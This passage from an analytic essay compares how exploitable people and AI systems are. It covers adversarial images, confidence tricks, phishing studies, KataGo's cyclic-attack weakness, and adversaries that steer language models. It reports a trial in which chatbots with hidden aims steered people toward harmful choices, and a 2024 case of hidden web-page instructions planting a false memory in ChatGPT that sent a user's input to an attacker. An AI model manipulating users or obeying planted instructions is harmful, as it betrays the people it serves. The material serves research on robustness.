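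The adversarial pictures raised people's error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the upside-down version, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which evidently describes the same experiment. The patterns also influenced people when both answers were wrong. When shown an aeroplane with a pattern for "dog", they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance. But people with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object.

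Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments without a time limit. In each, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Sometimes the question made little sense, such as when both pictures showed an omelette. People's choices moved about 3 to 7 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction the networks predicted. In one experiment, with changes of only 2 levels out of 255, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to design the patterns made it 85.3% of the time.

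These effects are real but tiny. They appear when people have to guess or when the picture gives them almost no other information. Participants who only had to say what was in a single altered picture made relatively few errors, even with the largest changes in these three experiments.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had already criticized stronger claims. Their main target was a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, which used images that look like nonsense to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. The study found that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues point out that with 48 images and 48 possible labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as agreeing. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted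 as agreeing. On average, participants chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance.

The choice of wrong answers also mattered. One image contained a bright orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. "Volcano" is a reasonable guess if the alternatives are random objects, but Dujmović and colleagues offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With alternatives like these, people's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, against 25% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the brief-viewing experiment found a real effect but stress that it reduced people's accuracy by less than 10 points. The later experiments with unlimited viewing fit this criticism well, since people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', but only slightly.

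Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect. They computed patterns using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest patterns, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Spread evenly over the picture, the largest patterns would change each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255. Patterns of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

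Small changes to a picture can greatly change what people see in it, at least when they see it for less than a second. It is harder to say whether those people are mistaken. If nine viewers in ten no longer see a dog, the altered picture may really contain a faint but recognizable bird. Elsayed and colleagues discuss this problem and rely on the judgement of people with unlimited time to establish what their pictures show. Go doesn't have this ambiguity, because its rules determine whether KataGo's ring of stones is captured.

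*Visual Persuasion* (2026) found that people were substantially more likely to choose images optimized to sway AI models than the unedited originals. Perhaps the new images were simply more attractive, which is also how ordinary advertising works. But an adversary may not care whether a picture tricks people or appeals to them, as long as it gets them to do what the adversary wants.

### The stages of a long con

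A confidence trick works on trust, and usually on greed as well. In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described how professional American swindlers worked in the early twentieth century. One of their most profitable schemes, known as the wire, went roughly like this:

1. A swindler called the roper finds a wealthy traveller, often on a train or a ship, and makes friends.
2. The roper introduces the target to a partner, the inside man, who poses as a telegraph official. The inside man explains that he can delay the results of horse races, so that his friends can bet on races that are already over.
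3. The target makes a small bet in what looks like a busy betting shop, and wins. The shop is fake, and the clerks and the other customers are all accomplices. Swindlers called this win the convincer.
4. The swindlers find out how much money the target can raise, and send the target home to get it.
5. The target bets everything and loses through an apparent misunderstanding, for example by backing a horse to win when the tip was for second place.
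6. The swindlers get rid of the target, sometimes by staging a violent quarrel from which everyone has to flee. They have already bribed the local police, and the target can hardly complain without admitting to an attempt to cheat a bookmaker.

By the time the large bet comes, even a sensible target has quite a lot of evidence for making it. The tip worked, the shop paid out and other customers seem to be winning, but the swindlers control all of this evidence. Many of Maurer's targets were successful businessmen, so being good at judging ordinary deals evidently did not protect them, and may have made them overconfident.

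The con supports premise 2, but robbing one person this way takes days or weeks, a room full of accomplices and a good deal of acting skill. Pelrine, by contrast, could beat KataGo alone in a single game.

### How often trained staff fall for phishing

Phishing takes much less effort. The adversary sends an email that seems to come from someone the recipient already trusts, such as their employer, so the adversary doesn't need to spend weeks building trust. The email asks the recipient to click a link or enter a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to test their staff, so there is good evidence of how often people fall for them at work.

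Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomized experiment with 19,789 employees of a large Californian health system, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Over eight months in 2023, the employer sent each employee about one test phishing email a month. The click rate depended mostly on the story in the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a link, and by the end 56% had clicked on at least one.

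Most of the risk came from ordinary employees who were caught by one email or another, although a small group was unusually vulnerable. Employees received seven or eight emails each on average, and the average click rate was about 13%. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have clicked at least once and about 1% would have clicked four times or more. The actual figures were 56% and 3.5%.

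Training hardly helped. The employer randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training, which appeared as soon as they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which probably explains much of why the effect was so small. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

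For an organization, the chance that at least one person clicks matters more than the average. If ten employees receive the vacation email and decide independently, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.692¹⁰, or about 97%. In most attacks, though, a click is only the first step, and far fewer people go on to give away a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 rounds of test emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. The overall click rate was 12.5%, but in tests that asked for login details, the rate of handing them over was only 3%.

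The university data also bear on Kosoy's argument that a human professional would probably not fall for the same trick twice. Of the employees who clicked on one test email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. But Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking itself raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, even though employees saw a page of advice immediately after the first click. The effect was stronger when the two emails used similar means of persuasion.

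This is only weak evidence against Kosoy, who was talking about Go professionals. An employee who clicks on a test email loses nothing and can close the advice page. Advice that appealed to emotion, or encouraged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. The employees were also mostly experts in something other than email security, so these rates show that competent people are exploitable, but not that they are exploitable at what they do best.

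### Manipulation by AI systems

A chatbot can hold the kind of conversation that took a roper days. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that was more than the person needed or a habit of self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI system.

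One version of the system tried to help the participant. Another had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards a harmful option, and a third had a similar aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| AI system | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

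These are large effects for a single conversation. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful system and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim, still a gap of more than 26 points. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so whoever deploys such a system may not need to know much about manipulation. Most participants also found the manipulative systems helpful. In the purchase scenarios, only 13% of those who talked to the system with just a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who talked to the system that also had the tactics.

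The decisions were hypothetical, so participants didn't risk losing money or a friend. People may think harder, or ask someone else before acting, when they have something to lose. The participants were also volunteers with no particular expertise in the choices they faced. The trial is therefore better evidence about people taking advice on unfamiliar matters than about financial advisers or therapists, who could check the system's advice against what they already knew.

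## Testing people and AI systems with the same attack

A manipulative chatbot got about 60% of people to switch to a harmful purchase, while the cyclic adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. These rates don't show that KataGo is the easier target, because a success rate depends on the effort put into the attack as well as the target's weakness. The adversary had trained on about a million games against KataGo, while the chatbot had only one conversation with each stranger.

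### Unlimited practice against one opponent

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary extensive query access to KataGo, meaning that it could try inputs and observe the responses. The adversary could consult KataGo's network during matches as well as in training. At 600 visits per move, it examined tens of thousands of simulated positions per game. KataGo was a frozen model, so it learned nothing from the queries or the matches. Wang and colleagues think these conditions are realistic because attackers can often run their own copy of a Go program.

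An opponent can study a grandmaster's past games, but can't ask for replies to ten thousand variations of a position or erase the grandmaster's memory of the last attempt. The developers of the Leela odds bots got around these limits only by practising on an imitation of human players.

A reader of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* made this objection by imagining someone who queried a "Magnus simulator" millions of times to train a program that could beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The reader considered this a borderline case of really beating Carlsen. The post's author saw no fundamental difference between this and studying Carlsen's games with a computer before playing him.

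The two disagreed about who deserves the credit, which doesn't matter much to anyone who relies on the program. But the simulator does matter when comparing KataGo with people. If a million games against a copy of Carlsen would also turn up a simple way to beat him, KataGo's defeat shows that it is easy to copy, not that machines have more blind spots than people. That is still a practical disadvantage, because if two experts have equally many weaknesses, the one nobody can copy is safer.

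### The novice's games

Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, which shows that the adversary is bad at ordinary Go. The games were not a fair test of whether novices are robust in a way that KataGo is not. The adversary's search modelled Wang as KataGo, so most of its predictions about his next move must have been wrong.

*Human games* acknowledges this flaw but predicts that the adversary would have lost even with an accurate model of Wang, because it also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. The team later let the public play the adversary on the KGS server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, though its model of these opponents was presumably inaccurate too.

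The prediction is plausible, but an attacker with a wrong model of its opponent can miss a capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo itself. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the ring escape. In some cases, this was because it modeled KataGo as playing without search and not defending.

Even with an accurate model of Wang, the adversary would still have kept everything else it had learned from playing KataGo. A fair test would train a new adversary against Wang from the start, which is impossible without a copy of Wang. That test probably wouldn't be very informative anyway, since ordinary good play is enough to beat a novice. A test against a professional would be more interesting, but nobody has run one.

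### What has to match

A fair comparison would have to match at least five conditions.

| Condition | KataGo under attack | People in typical experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The adversary can evaluate any position with KataGo's network | The adversary sees only what people do |
| Attempts | About a million training games | Often one per person |
| Time | Up to an hour or more per move | From 63 milliseconds for a picture to hours for a chess game |
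| Stakes | KataGo has nothing to lose | Usually small, as with a harmless test email |
| Memory | Nothing carries over to the next game | People remember the trick and may expect it |

Giving people more attempts is a hard way to match the repeated tests run on AI systems. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. A person's thousandth attempt would partly measure fatigue.

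Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on psychologists' comparisons of adults with infants and animals to distinguish competence, what a creature or machine knows, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Sometimes the competence is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract was all that kept it from speaking, but it still failed to learn the grammar.

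Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, such as the simulated blur of the eye in the cat-and-dog experiment. They can give people the machine's limitations, such as a fixed list of labels to choose from. Or they can adapt the task to each. For example, people can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. Neural networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on patches selected by testing people, which looked like a basic difference in how they see. But when another team selected patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy collapsed in the same way.

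This suggests that a fair test of exploitability should give each target an adversary with the same opportunity to find that target's weaknesses. The tricks themselves should differ, because neither the ring of stones used against KataGo nor the gorilla used against radiologists would work on the other target.

The distinction also helps to interpret failures. The chess masters' losses to Leela were often failures of performance, and more time to think reduced them. KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups looks more like missing competence. KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave a likely explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post. The network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, one step at a time. It can count the empty points around a group by adding up partial counts along the stones, which works if the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a ring,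 the partial counts can keep circulating, so the network may count the same empty points several times and rate the group as safe.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right. In many test positions, the error disappeared when someone edited the board to break the ring. Wu also estimated that such large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training gave KataGo few chances to learn a better way of counting.

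Even careful comparisons can mislead. Firestone's example of a deep difference was that one type of network without feedback connections could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning.

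People can also judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". The claim that a Go professional would not fall for the same trick twice may be true, but researchers have tested it far less than they have tested KataGo.

### Building a simulator from human choices

In 2020 the researchers Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built something like a Magnus simulator for very simple decisions. In one of their experiments, people chose between two options 100 times and found out after each choice whether it had earned a reward. An adversary decided when each option would pay, and tried to make people prefer one of them, the target option. The method has four steps:

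1. Record how people choose when no adversary is interfering.
2. Train a neural network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
3. Train the adversary against this network, which can play as many games as necessary without getting tired or suspicious.
4. Let the adversary play new people. The network follows each person's choices, and the adversary uses the network's internal state to decide where to put the next reward.

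The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it couldn't simply give the target option more. But people collected a reward only if they chose the option that had it. The adversary could therefore reward the target option early, wait until a person preferred it, and then assign the other option's rewards to trials when the person was unlikely to choose that option. People chose the target option on 70% of trials, compared with about half when nobody was steering them.

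In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four language models. The models played a space explorer looking for gold coins on two planets, and each prompt included the results of their earlier choices. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each model, using records of 100 or 200 runs.

| Target | Chose the target option without the adversary | With the adversary |
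| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 ended up at about the same rate as people, but it started much lower, so the adversary moved it by 38 percentage points and people by only about 20. The three newer models tended to settle on one planet soon after finding gold there and stayed even when it stopped yielding gold, so the adversary only had to get them to settle on the target planet. People were far more likely to try the other planet after a disappointment. GPT-3.5 also switched more often than the newer models, particularly once the target planet's rewards had run out.

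Ordinary results would not have revealed this weakness. When both planets give rewards at random and equally often, staying on one doesn't lower a player's expected reward. Gemini 1.5 earned about the same rewards as people in that version of the game, yet its adversary controlled almost all of its choices.

This is a much fairer comparison than the one between KataGo and the radiologists, because people and models faced the same task, reward rule and kind of adversary. But it still favours people in one respect, because all the GPT-4 runs came from a single model, so the adversary used against it could train on an imitation of its exact target. The adversary used against people learned from one group and then played others. It would probably have done better than 70% if it could have trained on an imitation of each person.

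People vary a lot in how they respond. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed adversarial manipulation in the same kind of task and found that 36% of people resisted it. Those who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options beforehand, and people's earlier choices predicted their susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60). If 36% of the people in the 2020 experiment also stayed at 50%, the rest must have chosen the target option about 81% of the time to produce the 70% average. That higher rate may matter more than the average to an adversary who can choose its victims.

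### The trust game reverses the ranking

The same method gave a different result in a game about trust. An investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. An investor who never sends anything ends with 200 units. If the investor sends everything and the trustee always returns half, each ends with 300. A trustee who receives everything and returns nothing ends with 600.

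The adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as possible. It made 273 units on average from people and 377 from GPT-3.5. Both kept investing after poor repayments. It made only 205 from Gemini 1.5, which earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that their adversaries had to keep making generous repayments to encourage investment, and ended up with less than the models did.

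GPT-4 was thus far easier to steer than people when choosing between planets, and harder to exploit when money changed hands. But it did not distinguish well between exploitative and cooperative partners. Zhang and colleagues also trained a trustee that tried to make both sides' earnings equal. People recognized that it was fairly cooperative and kept investing, so both sides did well. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gradually invested less, even when it repaid them reasonably, so both sides earned less.

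These four models are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. A study from June 2026 included somewhat newer models.

### Nudges

A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as preselecting one option. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave fourteen language models a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player sees a table of hidden cells, in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. The player loses a few points for each cell they reveal before choosing a basket. Good players reveal enough to make a sensible choice without using up too many points.

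Some rounds offered a default basket at the start. Others suggested a random basket, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. The game could also make the cells in a random row cheaper to reveal, which was useful only if that row's prize was worth a lot.

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models that differed clearly from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default basket | 88% (51% chose the same basket with no default) | Several at 99% or 100% |
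| Random suggestion after a provisional choice | 25% | Many between 42% and 77%, but o3 Mini at 7% |
| Highlighted row that was not the best | 57% | Eight between 83% and 100% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on defaults and suggestions, but started with an unhelpful highlighted row 86% of the time.

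Accepting the default was often a good choice, even though the game simply picked the basket with the most prizes and ignored how much each type was worth. People's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when there was a default, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. Judging by the payoffs, people and models used defaults equally well. But people turned the default down 12% of the time, while some models accepted it automatically. An adversary who controlled the default could exploit those models very easily.

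Random suggestions show the difference better because following them blindly has no advantage. People's earnings stayed at 171 to 174 points with suggestions, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

The same model can also be more or less susceptible than people, depending on how much reasoning its operator pays for. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. It also accepted 64% of early suggestions and only 13% of late ones, compared with 35% and 25% for people, although the timing of a suggestion didn't affect its value. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did, but at about 100 times the cost.

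This isn't quite a test of exploitability, because nobody designed the nudges to defeat a particular target. Both models and people might do worse against an adversary that had practised on them. But it does show that some models overreact to features that any website might have.

### Easy questions and repeated mistakes

Models can also fail when nobody is trying to influence them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar versions.

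The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got every family of question versions right at least once. But when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and different versions, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

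In Firestone's terms, the best models mostly seem to have the competence for these tasks but don't always show it. But more time to reason doesn't solve the problem. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

The exam is good for finding unreliable behaviour but poor for ranking models against people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them. An exam made up of optical illusions would be just as unfair to people. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 visual questions, argues that researchers should separately establish what people can solve and what models get wrong.

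People are not perfectly consistent either. In one comparison in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to different wordings of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. Reversing the order of the answers to a survey question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by half a point or less for three models, but by 10.6 points for a model from the company Mistral. A model that is consistent in one way may also be inconsistent in another. A model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but contradicted itself on opposite statements about personality about 21% of the time, more often than people did.

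A mistake is more useful to an adversary if the target repeats it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right. Later in the session, they again answered the questions they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, so their mistakes were not just random slips.

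Suppose two targets each get one question in twenty wrong, the first at random and the second always on the same questions. An adversary can't tell when the first will make its next mistake, but only has to find one question the second gets wrong and ask it again.

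## Reusing an exploit: memory, scale and speed

An adversary gains nothing by repeating a question if the target has since learned the right answer. Human experts can sometimes learn it without losing a game themselves. Ke Jie, one of the world's strongest Go players when he lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in 2026 that people can now beat the best programs. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026), he explained that someone had set a very weak program against a strong one. Humans then found that they could copy the weak program's muddled style and wear down the strong one, even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

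This is evidently the cyclic attack. Ke also said that he would certainly have won in 2017 if he had known about it. Nobody can test that, because AlphaGo's developer never released the program. Ke also did not say which current programs he meant. But he had learned the idea from other people's work, and a professional can learn of a warning about a trap in the same way.

### Who learns from a defeat

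Some Go positions fool people and programs for the same reason. An "eye" is an empty point surrounded by a group of stones, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. As a rule of thumb, players treat an eye as false, meaning it doesn't count, if the opponent holds at least two of the four corner points around it. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself. Its two eyes look false but work as real ones, so the group is safe.

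In an interview published by the Go website Go Magic in March 2026, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said that this shape can trick humans at first, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A neural network depends much more on having seen enough examples, so it applies the usual rules to these rare groups and gets them wrong.

People do much worse at learning from fraud. Criminals trade "sucker lists" of people who have already lost money, and the US Federal Trade Commission warns that some then contact the victims and offer to recover the money for a fee. The offer attracts victims because they remember the first fraud. Clicking on one test email also seems to have made the university staff slightly more likely to click on the next.

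Better feedback is a likely reason for the contrast. A Go player sees which stones were captured and can replay the game, whereas a fraud victim may never find out which parts of the story were false, and the next story will be different. So Kosoy's claim that a professional would probably not fall for the same trick twice is plausible for experts who get clear feedback in their own field, but it is a poor description of people in general.

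A model whose parameters are frozen learns nothing lasting from a defeat, though the product built around it may keep a record. Many chatbots now save notes about earlier conversations and add them to the model's input at the start of later ones. These notes normally belong to one user, so a warning saved in one person's account doesn't protect anyone else.

Attackers can also target an AI's memory. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions on a web page could plant a false memory in ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed, including in new conversations. OpenAI closed that leak, but the example shows that a memory feature can make an exploit last longer instead of stopping it.

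The operator can also keep a memory outside the model. Tseng suggests defences that update a Go program while the adversary is still learning to beat it. For a chatbot, an operator might look for an account that sends thousands of slight variations on one request. These measures would make query access less useful, but only when the adversary has to go through the operator. They wouldn't stop someone from downloading KataGo and practising against it in private.

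### Three attempts to repair a Go program

Retraining is the closest most systems come to learning from a defeat. Go should be a good place to try it, because the programs are far better than people, the adversary can only choose among legal moves, and a human can explain to a novice how to defend against the cyclic attack. Tseng's team wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary would need a lot of compute to learn to beat.

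Wu had already begun one repair. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games against itself started from hand-made positions that contained rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. This training worked well against the attack Wu knew about. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, the May 2023 version of KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original cyclic adversary, even without search.

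The team then trained the adversary against the repaired program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that the defence had taken, with only a slight variant of its old strategy. Another adversary found a new strategy, which the team named the gift attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives.

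Wu examined the gift attack and reported, in comments on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, that the network's predictions in these positions are the same whichever version of the repetition rule is in force. The rule affects the right move in far fewer than one position in a thousand, so the network has probably learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects it fairly easily.

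For another defence, the team repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it had retained those defences, but it still lost to new adversaries.

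The last defence used a vision transformer, a network design borrowed from image recognition that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested Wu's explanation that the fault lay in how information travelled between neighbouring points. The team trained a Go program with this design from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals, but it also misjudged rings. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at a low level of search, and an adversary trained against it did far better.

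| Repaired program | New attack | Program's search per move | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
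| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* and the other figures from Tseng. A human expert on the team carried out several of these attacks by hand.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. Before any repair, the original adversary won almost every game at 4,096 visits, while the separate adversary trained against the nine-round version stalled at a 4% win rate after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. But at 256 visits, the newer adversary was winning over 60% of games after only 500 days, faster than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. This kind of retraining therefore gives real protection to a defender who can run a lot of search, but much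 less to one who needs quick answers.

Wu attributes the pattern to the enormous number of kinds of ring. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, the group inside can be alive or dead, and there may be a second race to capture stones outside it. Each adversary finds one or two combinations that KataGo handles badly and gains nothing by finding more. Retraining fixes those combinations and leaves most of the others. The differences hardly matter to a human, since the same defence works against nearly all the combinations.

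This is a more serious failure of memory than forgetting. KataGo retained what it learned from each defeat, but what it learned was too narrow. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the cause isn't just the way KataGo's network passes information around the board. Tseng thinks self-play is a more likely cause, because it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose.

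The design of the network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of layer in one network. On 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70.4% with an ordinary network to 23.9% with the mixed one. But these were recorded games, so the adversary could not adapt to the new network. The vision transformer also did well against the original adversary, then lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

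### KataGo in 2026

Wu said in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position, and some unusual combination of a large ring and other factors will still defeat it.

KataGo has kept improving at ordinary Go. Its website announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and later in the year the project released networks based on transformers. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, an article on Go Magic, describes a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time because humans can no longer compete with KataGo on even terms. He won two of the three games, apparently without using any known exploit.

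None of this settles how exploitable the newest networks are. Tseng's results make it unwise to infer much from the networks' strength, their use of transformers or their success against old attacks. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out.

Some older flaws in Go programs seem to be fixed for practical purposes. Programs used to misread ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, and a complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. A member of the research team who commented on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* said that developers created specific countermeasures and that players can no longer use either weakness to beat top programs consistently. A flaw with a few recognizable forms is probably much easier to fix than one with thousands.

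### A repair can reach every copy

When a repair does work, every copy of an AI system can receive it at once, which no group of people can match. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the company, which reviews Go games online, had switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network about a week after its release. All members got the stronger analysis immediately. They didn't have to take a course and couldn't skip the upgrade, whereas many hospital employees closed their phishing training page after ten seconds.

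The advantage depends on who controls the copies. An operator who runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone, while a developer who publishes a model can only offer a new version. For example, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists a network that competitive players trained privately in 2024 and released the following year. It was probably at least as strong as the official networks in normal games, but the page warns that it might lack later fixes for particular blind spots. Nobody else can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

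Error correction therefore favors human experts in some ways and AI systems in others. A human expert learns faster from one defeat and generalizes better, but has to pass the lesson on to colleagues who may not listen. An AI system learns slowly and often too narrowly, but every updated copy then has the lesson. AI looks worst next to human experts between the first successful attack and a working repair, when an adversary can repeat the exploit on a target that is sure not to have learned. How bad this is depends on how much the adversary can gain in that time.

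### What repetition is worth to an attacker

An attacker's expected return is

$$R = N(pL - c) - C$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $L$ is what the attacker gains from a success, $c$ is the cost of each attempt and $C$ is the cost of discovering the exploit in the first place.

Suppose a con artist succeeds with one target in ten and takes $5,000 from each victim, for an average gain of $500 per attempt. If each attempt costs $500 in time, travel and accomplices, the con artist only breaks even on average, however many people they target. Now suppose an exploit against an AI system has the same success rate and gain, but costs $100,000 to find and $1 to repeat. The attacker makes an average of $499 per attempt, so they can expect to recover the $100,000 after 201 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the expected profit is $4.89 million.

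Both targets are equally easy to fool here, but the main cost of the AI exploit comes only once, while the con artist's recurs every time. The cyclic attack roughly fits this pattern. The 2,223 days of graphics processor time behind it would cost about $53,000 at $1 an hour. After that, Pelrine needed only his own time to win each game.

By the same sum, if the operator notices the exploit and blocks it within 200 attempts, the attacker loses money and has to pay for a new discovery to start again. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo against them. An operator who blocks each exploit quickly could therefore make finding flaws unprofitable, even if the system always has another one.

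Relying on this has two problems. A variant of an old exploit can be much easier to find than the original, as the adversary that recovered a 92% win rate shows. And some attackers, such as spies or saboteurs, don't need to make a profit.

### Class breaks

The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "class break" for an attack that defeats a whole class of systems instead of a single one. His standard example is an operating system flaw that lets an attacker take over every computer running it. A skilled burglar still has to pick the lock at each house. With software, one skilled person can find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, and many unskilled people can then run the program from anywhere. In the formula, a class break makes $c$ very small and lets many attackers share a single $C$.

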